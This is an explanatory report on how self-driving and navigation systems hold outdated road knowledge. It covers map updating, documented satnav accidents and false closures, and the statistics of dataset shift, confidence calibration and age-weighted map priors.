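# Driving systems that rely on outdated maps and learned road rules

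## How cars store what they know about roads and rules

Cars and their drivers rely on stored knowledge of where the streets run, which way traffic may go, and what the law requires at a junction. When a road changes, that knowledge stays out of date until somebody updates it. In Edinburgh, the city council built steps on Greenside Lane and closed it to traffic, but Apple Maps and Google Maps kept directing drivers down it, and several vehicles got stuck. Hogg (2024), in *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council*, quotes a delivery driver who was following the satnav and also remembered using the lane before. Google corrected its map once it learned of the steps. The council asked Apple to do the same and put up a temporary barrier while it waited.

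Both the phone and the driver's memory held stale knowledge, meaning information that was right when recorded but no longer matches the road or the law. A self-driving car can hold such knowledge in four places. It has a navigation map for choosing the route and, in many designs, a high-definition (HD) map of individual lanes. Engineers write traffic rules into its software. It may also use a driving model, a neural network trained on driving data, which stores what it has learned in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts.

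Cars store road information in several ways, and each is updated differently when a street changes. Pittsburgh changed part of Broad Street from two-way to one-way after complaints about speeding and sideswipes. According to CBS News' *Confusion and frustration mount after sudden changes to heavily traveled Pittsburgh road*, some drivers kept coming the wrong way, and one told a resident that her GPS still showed a two-way road.

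### The navigation map

A navigation map describes the network at the level of whole roads. Each street is a line between junctions, with attributes such as its name, speed limit and permitted direction of travel. Making Broad Street one-way means editing one attribute. Routing software searches the network for a good path.

The mapmaker first has to learn of the change. Google uses imagery and data from authorities, and its staff vet that data and correct errors. According to TomTom's *Behind the map*, the company compares location traces from 600 million connected devices with its maps every day and receives hundreds of thousands of user reports a month. In *Sat Nav inputs*, a thread on HERE's forum, a user asked how a one-way order gets into satnavs. The company replied that it verifies users' edits before adding them to the database it supplies to customers, and that local authorities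 do send in road changes, though some are missing or incomplete.

*How AI and imagery build a self-updating map* describes a more direct check that Google has tried for speed limits. When Google's systems flag a limit as probably wrong, the company asks a partner that already photographs roads for a picture of a speed limit sign on that stretch. Software and staff then read the limit off the sign and update the map.

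Google states that it updates its map "every second of every day", but that rate is for the whole map, and an individual street can wait much longer. In Eagle, Idaho, a "no left turn" sign went up at a downtown junction in October. Idaho News 6's *GPS still directing drivers to make an illegal left turn* reports that when a local station tested a GPS there months later, it still gave the instruction to turn left. A lawsuit covered by Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, alleges a nine-year delay in updating the map, despite reports from users.

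After a mapmaker corrects its database, the correction still has to reach the car. *How to Fix or Report a Mapping Problem*, a US government advice page, warns owners of dedicated navigation devices that they may have to install new maps by hand, sometimes for a fee. TomTom's *Map Update Service* offers four updates a year. At that pace, a correction that just misses one release waits about three months for the next. Connected cars download maps without the owner's help, but Ford (2023) told customers it could not give a fixed schedule because the frequency of updates depends on the map supplier.

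Some products update urgent information more often than the rest of the map. Sygic, which makes a navigation app, keeps live traffic and reported closures in a layer that it refreshes online at short intervals. It keeps roads, speed limits and traffic regulations, including one-way orders, in a separate layer, which it used to update three times a year and now updates monthly.

A quarterly map release could miss a temporary traffic order, or include it only after the road had returned to normal. Lower Crediton Road in Okehampton, England, is normally one-way eastbound, but traffic ran the other way for six weeks during roadworks, according to Okehampton Today's *Police monitor Crediton Road after reports of drivers ignoring diversion signs*.

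Some automated functions also use navigation maps directly. TomTom says in *Next-generation navigation* that its map data reinforces driver assistance in Hyundai and Kia cars, so an error in that data may affect more than the spoken directions.

### The HD map

An HD map is made for the driving system rather than a human reader (*Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I*, 2023). *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists its usual contents as lane boundaries and centrelines, road markings, signs, poles and the positions of traffic lights. The industry usually expects an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres, though Wijaya and colleagues know of no official international document that sets this requirement. The map covers areas the sensors can't reach, more than 200 metres ahead or around a corner. The car also works out its own position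 by matching what it senses against the map, so even a faded lane line can cause a positioning error.

All this detail means there is more to correct on Broad Street. An editor may need to change the direction of one lane in the HD map, delete the centre line, add "do not enter" signs at one end and change how the lanes connect at both junctions. If the editor changes the signs but forgets the connections, the map will be inconsistent.

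Self-driving cars get their map knowledge from surveys. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* divides map production into data acquisition, map generation, semi-automated correction and validation, with people and software adding signs and logical information at the correction stage. According to Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps*, developers manually drive test cars around a city for a few weeks, record sensor data and annotate everything from crosswalks to speed limits.

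Repeating the survey is expensive, and Wijaya and colleagues conclude that specialist mapping fleets alone can't keep maps current. *Mind the map!* (2023) considers a maintainer who saves money by updating only every few years. The main alternative is crowdsourcing, in which ordinary cars record what they pass, a central server combines the observations, and the operator sends an update back to the fleet. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips, built its mapping this way through agreements with six carmakers. Wijaya and colleagues see uncertain data as the major drawback, because cheap sensors make more mistakes than survey equipment and the server has to distinguish changed roads from bad readings.

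Some types of entry should change faster than others. Wijaya and colleagues present one scheme with four layers. Moving vehicles and pedestrians are in a layer that changes within seconds, fallen trees in one that changes within minutes, and roadworks and lane closures in one that changes over hours. Lanes, traffic signals and traffic rules are in a "permanent static" layer, which changes over days or longer. Broad Street's new direction belongs in this last layer. Crediton Road is harder to place because roadworks led to a new traffic rule there.

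### Hand-written rules

For two decades, most self-driving software worked as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Sensors collect data, a localisation module places the car on its map, perception identifies objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control operates the steering and brakes. In such a system, engineers can write traffic law into the planner as explicit instructions: stop at a red light, give way to traffic with priority, never drive the wrong way along a lane.

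The rule that a car must follow its lane's direction still applies after Broad Street becomes one-way. But the planner gets that direction from the map or from perception, and if that input is out of date, the car drives the wrong way even though the rule is correct.

When the law changes, an engineer has to find the relevant code, rewrite it, test it and release new software to the fleet. Each car stays out of date until it installs the release. The engineer can, however, read the old rule and see whether the new one has replaced it. Nebot and Berrio Perez list easier debugging and independent replacement of parts among the strengths of modular systems, but they also warn that there are so many possible situations that engineers may spend years adding special cases.

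Rules and maps aren't always separate. Axios notes that developers can attach local driving advice to the map, such as staying below the speed limit on a certain stretch or stopping beyond the line at a junction with poor visibility. If the city later improves the view, the advice becomes outdated even though the lanes and the law haven't changed.

### The weights of a driving model

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training in two phases. In imitation learning, developers record people driving and train the network to predict how the driver used the controls in each scene. In reinforcement learning, they train it on difficult situations, many of them simulated, with a numerical reward for wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions by the human supervisor.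 Developers then compress the trained model and send it to cars over the air.

During training, the network learns general tendencies, such as keeping right and expecting oncoming traffic on a street about as wide as Broad Street with cars parked facing both ways. It doesn't need to store an entry for Broad Street itself. Thousands of recordings contribute a little to each tendency, and each weight affects many tendencies, so an engineer has no line to edit when the street changes. Engineers usually have to gather recordings of the new situation, retrain the network, check that its other behaviour hasn't suffered, and release a new version. The correction is delayed by the time all these steps take, and they begin only after someone has noticed the problem.

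Recent recordings can also capture outdated driving habits. Two days after Weiss Road in London became one-way, about half of drivers were still turning in, according to Putney.news' *Two days in, Weiss Road drivers are still going the old way* (2026). A model that copies human driving would copy them too, unless developers filtered them out. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a curated dataset of good driving for the first phase, but its curators would have to know that the street had changed.

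The other remedy is to add a rule outside the network without changing its weights. A filter that rejects any path against the legal direction could stop the car from entering Broad Street the wrong way on the day the order takes effect. The filter would need a current map or a reliable way to read the signs.

### Outdated, wrong, missing and unseen

Reports of navigation errors often mix several kinds of failure, most of which involve no change to a road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google Maps displayed new but false information that Scotland's A9 was closed, and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. The Indian Express' *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain’s deadliest tidal path* reports that a delivery van following GPS directions ended up on the Broomway, a roughly 600-year-old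 footpath across tidal mud that was never intended for vehicles. More frequent updates would not have helped in either case if they contained the same error.

A driving system's knowledge can also be missing from the start rather than outdated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a sign detector developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, and a rare sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it.

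Some errors come from perception rather than stored knowledge. Axios describes a Tesla whose Autopilot mistook a low moon for a yellow traffic light and kept slowing down. An analyst quoted there argued that an HD map would have prevented the mistake by showing that there were no traffic lights at that spot. This is a good argument for storing knowledge in the car, but the same map could lead the car to dismiss a real light installed after the map was made.

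To call a failure outdated, an investigator needs to show that the entry or behaviour was once right, when the road changed, and what the car was still using. The evidence for this can be thin even in simple cases. On Broad Street, residents said that some wrong-way drivers didn't know about the change and others didn't want to go around.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and drift

Machine-learning researchers describe these changes with probabilities. If x is the system's input, such as a camera image, and y is the right response to it, then p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each response is to be right for that input.

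In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A red light still means stop, but the images look different.

In a concept shift, the correct response to an input, p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. Crediton Road is close to a pure case. Halfway along it, with no sign in view, the street looked the same from one week to the next, but the required direction of travel changed from eastbound to westbound. At the junctions, the new signs also changed the view, so a real one-way conversion usually combines concept shift with covariate shift, in which p(x) changes. The categories also overlap in the literature. Hodge and colleagues list a car built for US roads and imported to the UK under covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and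 road layouts differ. But the car must also drive on the other side of the road, which is a concept shift.

Drift means any change over time in the process that generates the data. A city that gains cycle lanes, delivery robots and one-way schemes over ten years drifts from recordings made at the start, because both its scenes and its rules have changed.

Drift makes a system's knowledge outdated in the strict sense only when it involves a concept shift, meaning that what the system learned is no longer true. The system will then do the wrong thing even if it recognises the scene perfectly. After a pure covariate shift, the learned rule is still true but the system may fail to apply it, which is closer to missing knowledge or poor perception.

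### How current systems combine maps and learning

By 2026 the industry had moved a long way from modular towards end-to-end driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. They describe similar plans at Rivian, whose cars select and upload unusual events for retraining. Much of this account relies on the companies' own publications. Tesla's figures imply that cars using Full Self-Driving travel about seven times as far between collisions as the average US driver, but only 1.7 times as far as Teslas that people drive themselves with modern safety features. The figures sort collisions by severity, so they don't show how many involved outdated knowledge.

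Older ways of storing this knowledge are still used alongside learned networks. A driver using Tesla's system still picks a destination in the navigation system, and the network drives the resulting route. Nebot and Berrio Perez list maps and a desired trajectory among the inputs an end-to-end model may receive. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety process in which developers deploy a learned component with a run-time monitor that checks whether the design assumptions still hold on the road.

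NVIDIA's design, developed with Mercedes, runs a learned driving policy beside a conventional rule-based system. An evaluator tracks the learned policy's confidence in real time and hands control to the rule-based system when that confidence drops. At Broad Street, this helps if the new signs lower the policy's confidence. But if the policy has encountered many similar two-way streets, its confidence may stay high, and the rule-based system would not take over.

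## Reported accidents and errors involving satellite navigation

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, asked two US safety agencies and police departments in the United States and Germany for data on accidents involving satellite navigation. They found no official dataset, so they built their own from news stories. Public health researchers had already used newspapers this way to study rare events that official statistics don't separate out, such as collisions between wheelchairs and motor vehicles.

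### The "Death by GPS" study

The team searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published in 2010 or later, so that the results would cover smartphone apps as well as dedicated devices. Because LexisNexis returns at most 1,000 stories per query, the researchers refined their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read every article, removed the opinion columns, and kept the more detailed story when two journalists had covered the same accident. That left 158 stories, each about a different incident.

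Two coders, both with master's degrees in computer science and in geography or geoinformatics, then sorted the incidents into categories. They drew up the categories from 10 randomly chosen articles, then each coded the same 40 articles. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across the categories and was 0.79 for the technological cause of the incident. Each coder then coded part of the remaining articles alone.

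The 158 incidents killed 52 people, two of them children. The paper reports 45 fatal incidents in its text and 44 in its table. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries. The rest led to property damage, legal trouble or a great deal of lost time, as when skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps ended up in Plagne, 715 km away in southern France.

Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In 51 of these, a single vehicle hit something other than a road user, most often a building, wall or guardrail on a road that was too narrow for the vehicle. Another 26 crashes involved other vehicles, and 13 involved pedestrians or cyclists. In the other incidents, 31 drivers got stranded or stuck, 25 made long detours, seven drove on the wrong side of the road for some distance, and five trespassed.

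Lin and colleagues compared the crashes in the news stories with a representative US sample of crashes reported by police. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the news stories but 15% of the US sample. Crashes into overhead bridges, buildings, walls and guardrails made up 42% of the crashes in the news stories and less than 2% of the US sample. The comparison is loose, partly because journalists are more likely to write a satnav story about a lorry stuck under a bridge than about an ordinary rear-end collision.

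The coders also recorded what had gone wrong with the technology:

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect attributes of a road | 64 |
| – physical characteristics, such as surface or width | 30 |
| – clearance height | 17 |
| – traffic rules, such as "no left turn" | 5 |
| – temporary blockage | 3 |
| – ferry line shown as a road | 3 |
| – country border | 2 |
| – private area | 2 |
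| – bridge limitation | 2 |
| Unclear or unsuitable instructions or display | 18 |
| Wrong or unexplained route preference | 18 |
| Wrong choice between places with similar names | 8 |
| Place name or address tied to the wrong coordinates | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect roads and other objects | 5 |

The main categories add up to 120 because the coders left the cause blank when an article gave too little information. Missing or incorrect attributes account for 53% of those 120. Most of these cases involve a vehicle that didn't suit the road, such as a truck under a low bridge or an ordinary car on a dirt track. The roads themselves were usually on the map. Lin and colleagues suspect mapping companies add roads faster than they add the details needed to route people along them safely.

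### What the study leaves unknown

"Missing or incorrect" covers a bridge height that nobody recorded, a height entered incorrectly, and a height that was right until new asphalt raised the road. Only the last is outdated knowledge. The study has no code for the age of the map data or the date a road changed, so its data don't show how many incidents outdated maps caused.

The traffic-rule and blockage cases seem most likely to involve outdated maps, since rules and obstructions change more often than bridges do. But a "no left turn" sign may have stood for twenty years without any mapmaker recording it, and a coder could reasonably file a washed-out bridge under physical characteristics. The eight cases in those two rows are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for outdated maps. News stories would also make a finer count difficult, because a reporter at the scene can see that a car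 is in the water but has to ask the mapmaker when it last updated that road.

Newspapers also choose which incidents to cover, which creates a distortion that researchers call newsworthiness bias. Some studies have found that the press over-reports deaths compared with lesser harm, so the 28% of incidents in the collection that were fatal can't be taken as the fatality rate for all serious navigation failures. Short delays, such as losing ten minutes to a new one-way street, hardly ever make the news, though they may be the most common result of an outdated map. Lin and colleagues also point to a bias in the other direction, since a death never enters the collection if the driver was alone and nobody knows that the navigation was on.

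Lin and colleagues also don't know what share of all such incidents their 158 represents, or how many journeys people completed safely with the same devices. Without those figures, nobody can use the 52 deaths to calculate a risk of death per journey or compare it with the risk of driving with a paper map. The researchers note that navigation devices have probably saved many lives too, for instance by guiding people to emergency help. Their collection is also geographically narrow, with 97% of the articles coming from five English-speaking countries.

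For *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012), Barry Brown and Eric Laurier observed and interviewed people who used navigation in their everyday driving. They sorted the problems into five groups: the destination, the route, maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the inflexibility of the device. According to Lin and colleagues, out-of-date map data was one of the main sources of frustration in that study. Drivers also had trouble when the device showed the car in the wrong place or failed to adapt to deliberate detours, but neither problem appeared among the 158 serious incidents. The evidence that outdated maps also cause deaths comes from individual cases.

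### Three roads that had changed

In Edinburgh, the city council built steps on Greenside Lane to bring the street into line with others nearby. It put up a barrier only after several vehicles had got stuck, though nobody reported an injury. Hogg's article in Fortune doesn't say when the council built the steps, but it reproduces residents' posts from 29 December 2023 and 18 January 2024, the later of which complained that it had happened again. If Google corrected its map as promptly as it says, most of the delay was in getting the news to the company, although residents were already posting about the lane in December. Hogg adds that a few steps are hard to spot in satellite images. Fortune had tested Google Maps and Apple Maps by 7 February, and neither sent drivers down the lane.

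On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party when his Jeep went off a broken bridge with no barrier in Hickory, North Carolina. It fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned. His family says he was following Google Maps. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* reports that the bridge had washed out in a flood in 2013, the night was dark and rainy, and Paxson was new to the area.

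The family sued Google for negligence in September 2023. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, they claim that several people had told Google Maps about the collapse in the years before the death. *Google Maps Lawsuit Alleges Inaccurate Map Killed Philip Paxson* quotes the complaint, which cites one such report from September 2020 and a reply that it was "in review". On that account, Google had two years to act on the warning. The complaint also describes the bridge as unmarked and without a barricade, and it names defendants besides Google. According to NewsNation, the plaintiffs' side said that no one wanted to take responsibility for the road.

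The current state of the lawsuit is unclear. Schoenbaum and the other journalists who covered it in September 2023 were describing the filing, so the claims about what Google knew are still the family's allegations. How to classify the case depends mainly on when the flood happened. If the bridge carried traffic until 2013 and Google Maps still routed cars over it in 2022, this is a clear case of outdated knowledge.

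The deaths near Bareilly, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, are harder to classify. Three men died in late November 2024 when their car fell from a bridge into the Ramganga river. A police officer quoted in Udayavani's *UP: Misled by ‘Google Maps’* (2024) said that floods earlier that year had destroyed the front part of the bridge and that "this change had not been updated in the system". By his account, the map was less than a year out of date. But the same article, like most of the coverage, calls the bridge partially constructed. If no traffic had ever crossed it, the map was wrong from the start, and updating it after the flood would have corrected only part of the error.

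Accounts also conflict on when the crash happened. Police put it at about 10 am on the Sunday. Heren's *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off unfinished bridge'* (2024) places it on Saturday night in fog, as the men returned from a wedding, while The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024) says they were on their way to one early on Sunday. The time affects how much of the gap the driver could have seen. The Logical Indian blames poor visibility and a lack of warning signs at the site.

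It is also unclear whether anyone had told Google about the missing section before the crash. Police opened a case against officials of both the public works department and Google Maps, according to PTI's *PWD, Google Maps officials face FIR over deaths on under-construction Bareilly bridge* (2024). Google said it was assisting the investigation. By naming both organisations, the police treated the open road as a failure alongside the map. The open road was also a failure at Snow Creek, where a solid barrier would have stopped a car whatever its map showed.

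### Closures that did not exist

In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9, a main road, as closed between Dunkeld and Pitlochry and diverted drivers onto the U163, a narrow lane with no passing places. The problem lasted from a Friday to the following Monday. Loupia describes motorhomes, a coach and a driver towing a boat on the lane, with some vehicles travelling at up to 65 km/h. When two vehicles met, everyone behind them had to reverse. One resident's usual ten-minute trip took about 45 minutes, and villagers feared that an ambulance or fire engine could not get through.

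Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, announced on the second day that the A9 was open, but the closures stayed on the map. Google later removed them and blamed a technical problem, but did not explain its cause. Laura Hansler, a local campaigner, said that Google acted after a member of her group contacted its Maps team in London. She also rejected the idea that an old diversion had been left on the map. If she is right, the closures were false from the start. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that users were still complaining of traffic problems days after Google said it had fixed the error.

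An earlier false closure on the A9 was connected to real roadworks. The Courier reported that the work began between Perth and Luncarty one April and that Google Maps showed the road as closed, although it stayed open throughout. Drivers ended up in villages such as Almondbank.

Over a holiday weekend in May 2025, false closures on Google Maps led thousands of German drivers to leave the motorways. Google said its traffic information came from public authorities, outside suppliers and users, but never identified which of these was at fault. In another German case, drivers called police to ask whether the A3 near Wiesbaden had reopened, although it had never closed, according to N1's *Jedna greška na prometnoj aplikaciji napravila kaos*. Nació Digital's *Els errors de Google Maps desperten la preocupació* reports that a Barcelona tunnel was falsely shown as closed and that the Catalan traffic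 service has contacted Google and Waze about routing errors.

Mapmakers must weigh the risk of false closures like these against the risk of missing real ones, as happened at the broken bridges. If the family's account is correct, Paxson might have lived had Google removed the Snow Creek bridge from its routes after one user's report. But a company that accepted every such report at once would let one mistaken or malicious user close a main road. Deliberate interference is a real risk. In 2020, deCourville recalls, a German artist made Google Maps show a traffic jam by reporting his location from 99 phones. Wrongly showing a bridge as closed usually causes a detour, while wrongly showing it as open can kill, so mapmakers have reason to accept weaker evidence for a collapse than for an ordinary closure. Detours can also cause problems, as they did on the A9, when a popular app sends everyone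 down the same lane.

Live information can also be true at first and become outdated within hours. Google Maps lets users report crashes, objects on the road and construction. It then asks other drivers whether the hazard is still there and normally deletes the report if nobody confirms it. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that in October 2026 this deletion was failing in some places, including Chicago. Alerts stayed active for hours or even days. A crash cleared by noon could still be on the map the next day, so in those areas a crash report was no longer good evidence that a crash was still there.

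### Why drivers follow the device

Lin and colleagues' data on these accidents point first to unfamiliar surroundings. Where the coders could tell, 78% of the incidents involved people from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don’t know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". Public comment, by contrast, tends to blame the driver. Lin and colleagues mention observers who wondered how a driver could keep going into a puddle that never seemed to end, or how a Belgian woman heading for a nearby railway station could reach Croatia without noticing the foreign road signs.

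That percentage should be treated with some caution. It rests on about 100 cases, because the coders could not tell where the driver came from in 37% of the incidents. People also use navigation more when they are away from home, so visitors would make up a high share of the incidents even if they were no more likely than locals to follow a bad instruction.

Some evidence suggests that satellite navigation changes how people attend to the road. Lin and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by Gilly Leshed and colleagues, *In-Car GPS Navigation* (2008), which found that drivers using these devices were less engaged with their surroundings. They also cite a simulation experiment by Aaron Gardony and colleagues, *How Navigational Aids Impair Spatial Memory* (2013), which suggests that the devices may make it harder for people to take in information about their environment and keep their bearings.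 A driver affected in these ways has less information to check the next instruction against. Neither finding shows that people will knowingly drive into an obstacle because a device directs them there.

Navigation displays sometimes hide a driver's mistake. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so navigation software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map, a technique called map matching. Lin and colleagues think this probably played a part in three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks that ran beside a road. The display would have shown the car on the road, and at night the driver had little else to judge the car's position by. One man drove ten kilometres along the track and jumped out before a train destroyed his car.

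Instructions can also be too simple for the location. At one roundabout, a device directed a driver to take the first left turn. The first opening on the left was a motorway exit ramp, and the legal turn came after it. She entered the motorway in the wrong direction at night and died. In another case, a driver whose screen showed only that she should go straight on ignored a "Yield" sign and hit a cyclist. New maps would not have helped either driver if the instructions had stayed the same.

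Drivers often have good reason to trust satellite navigation, which makes a bad instruction harder to recognise. Navigation is useful largely because it offers routes that drivers would not have found themselves, so an unexpected turn may be a useful shortcut or an error, and drivers may not be able to tell which until they get stuck. A British family who were stranded for four days on a muddy road in Australia had assumed that their odd route was a significant shortcut.

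The documented cases of changed roads don't fit well with the idea that drivers ignore what they can see. According to his family, Paxson was on an unlit approach in the rain with no barrier ahead of him, and there may have been fog at Bareilly. On the A9, a driver who could see open road ahead could not tell whether it was closed five miles further on. The delivery driver in Edinburgh knew the area, but this didn't help him because his memory was as out of date as the satnav.

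Lin and colleagues doubt that general warnings to watch the road do much good. They propose that a device should ask the driver to look around when the car's position repeatedly differs slightly from the map, and that visitors should get simpler routes than locals. They also suggest showing photographs of difficult junctions with arrows drawn on them. The mapmaker would have to replace these often, since a photograph of Greenside Lane from before the building work would have shown a road with no steps.

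## Why a system can be confident and out of date

The instruction to drive down Greenside Lane didn't change when the council built the steps, and nothing in it showed how old the map was. Self-driving software often attaches a confidence score to its output, such as 98% for "the lane continues ahead". This score often doesn't fall when the road changes, because it measures how well the current input agrees with what the system has stored or learned. That agreement can be very close even on a road whose rules changed last week.

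### What a confidence score measures

A neural network that chooses between several answers typically computes a raw score for each one, then converts the scores into positive percentages that add up to 100%. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the answer recorded for each training image gets a higher percentage. An output of 98% for "turn" therefore means, roughly, that the image resembles training images whose recorded answer was "turn". The calculation uses only the image and the weights, not the date, so the same image gets the same percentage the day after training and ten years later.

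Developers can check whether a network is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But this check also compares the network's answers with recorded data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that networks calibrated on their original data are rarely calibrated on data from a new setting.

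Confidence can still help reveal some kinds of change. Garg and colleagues start with test images whose right answers they know. If the network gets 5% of these wrong, they find the confidence level that 5% of the images fall below. They then estimate the error rate on new images, whose answers they don't know, as the share that falls below the same level. On standard collections of images and text, this method predicted accuracy at least twice as precisely as earlier ones.

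They also prove that no such method works for every change. Determining a network's accuracy from inputs alone requires a further assumption that fixes p(y|x), the right response to each input, in the new setting. For covariate shift, the assumption is that p(y|x) has stayed the same, which is false when a city changes a traffic rule.

### A lane on the map but not on the camera

In a car with a map, engineers can keep the stored belief separate from the sensor evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the weight each should have. Suppose the map shows a lane and the camera doesn't detect it. The prior is the probability that the lane still exists, before anyone considers the camera reading. In terms of odds, the rule is:

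odds after the reading = odds before × (chance of this reading if the lane exists ÷ chance of this reading if it has gone)

The detector's error rates determine the fraction in brackets. Rosen, Mason and Leonard use two in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*: the probability of missing a feature that is there and the probability of reporting one that isn't. For example, a detector might miss 4.5% of existing lanes and report a lane in 10% of the places that have none. The chance of an empty reading is then 4.5% if the lane exists and 90% if it has gone, so an empty reading is 20 times as likely if the lane has gone.

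A prior of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the lane. One empty reading divides the odds by 20, leaving about 5 to 1, or 83%. A second, independent empty reading divides them by 20 again, which lowers the probability to 20%.

The lane is still likely to exist even after a reading that is 20 times as likely if the lane has gone, because few mapped lanes have gone. Out of 10,000 mapped lanes, 100 have gone, and the detector correctly finds nothing in 90 of those places. The other 9,900 lanes still exist, but the detector misses about 446 of them. Most disagreements between map and camera are therefore detector errors, and a car that deleted a lane at every disagreement would delete about five existing lanes for each one that had gone.

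A prior of 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1, is much harder to shift. The probability is still about 96% after two contrary readings and 56% after three. It takes a fourth to bring it below half.

If the prior probability that the lane exists is 100%, no amount of evidence can change it. The probability that the lane has gone starts at zero, and zero multiplied by 20 is still zero, however many times the car drives past. Statisticians advise against using such priors for anything that could be false, a principle called Cromwell's rule.

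Engineers can break this rule without explicitly setting a prior to 100%. A planner that reads a lane's direction from the map and never checks it against the camera image behaves as if the prior that the map is correct were 100%. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, call a map used this way a hard prior and warn that it could lead to "confident but incorrect assumptions about the environment".

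The calculation also depends on the readings being independent. A camera may take 20 frames a second, and if a parked lorry hides the lane marking, all 20 will miss it for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one frame. Software that treated them as independent would become almost certain that a real lane had gone. A second car that passes an hour later, after the lorry has left, provides much better evidence.

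### A prior that weakens with age

The example so far gives the lane the same prior whether the survey took place yesterday or five years ago. Rosen and colleagues correct this with survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen. They give each mapped feature a survival function S(t), the probability that it lasts longer than time t. If the risk of disappearance is constant, S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which features disappear.

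Assume, purely for illustration, that 1% of lanes change each year and that the map was right on the day of the survey. With the same 20-to-1 detector, the probabilities are:

| Time since the survey | Prior | After one contrary reading | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.997% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 month | 99.9% | 98% | 75% |
| 1 year | 99% | 83% | 20% |
| 5 years | 95% | 49% | 5% |

At this rate of change, a prior of 99.99% is right for a map about four days old. If the software keeps using that prior for five years, two readings that contradict the map will still leave it 96% confident that the lane exists. With a prior that accounted for the map's age, the same readings would leave it 5% confident.

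Rosen and colleagues' method, the persistence filter, combines this gradual decay with every new detection. In one simulated example, the detector misses a feature that is present 20% of the time and reports one that is absent 20% of the time, so an empty reading favors the feature's absence by only 4 to 1. The filter's belief that the feature is still there declines during a long gap without readings, recovers quickly when detections resume, and drops soon after the feature vanishes. *PreSIST* (2026), a paper on predicting how long objects stay in place, similarly describes how detections adjust the belief when they arrive and the survival function controls how it fades between them.

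The risk that a mapped feature will disappear need not be constant. Rosen and colleagues give the example of a feature, such as a wall, that is probably permanent if it survives an early risky period. On a road, a temporary lane through a construction site should have a much shorter expected life than a lane between two kerbs.

Researchers have developed this idea furthest indoors. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, built a filter for household robots that starts with the histories of similar-looking objects and then learns from each object's own behaviour. Two mugs begin with the same expected stay of two days, but the filter becomes more confident in the one that stays put and less in the one that keeps moving. Its probability forecasts were better than those of a version of Rosen and colleagues' filter in 116 of 120 simulated sequences. Canh and colleagues also explain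 that any such filter has to make a trade-off, because a robot that never deletes anything fills its map with stale entries, while one that deletes too readily loses objects that were only out of view. They tested the filter on rooms rather than roads, where a wrong deletion could remove a real lane from the car's map.

An age-based prior lowers confidence equally in all old lanes of the same type, so the system still needs evidence from the road to tell which ones have changed.

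### Rule changes that leave the scene the same

In the lane example, the camera reading was 20 times as likely if the lane was gone as if it was still there. On Crediton Road, away from the signs, the scene looked the same whichever way traffic had to go. A camera image there is equally likely under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged.

A test that uses only images of the road cannot detect a rule change that leaves the distribution of those images, p(x), the same. Suppose a monitor compares each day's images with older ones and gives a false alarm on 5% of days. After such a rule change, it will still raise an alarm on 5% of days. More data would not help, because the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones.

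Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels (the right answers for the new data), a detector can find drift only if the inputs have changed. Their detector splits data into batches and measures how far the training data lies from an older reference set and from the new data. It raises an alarm if the two distances differ by more than chance would explain. If only the right answers changed, both distances would stay the same.

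*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that methods like this rely on inputs and right answers usually changing together. That is often a reasonable assumption on roads, because a new layout tends to bring cones, fresh paint or signs. Out-of-distribution detection also depends on visible differences. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that measure how far a new input is from the training data. A familiar street with a new rule stays close to the training data, so such a detector would treat it as normal.

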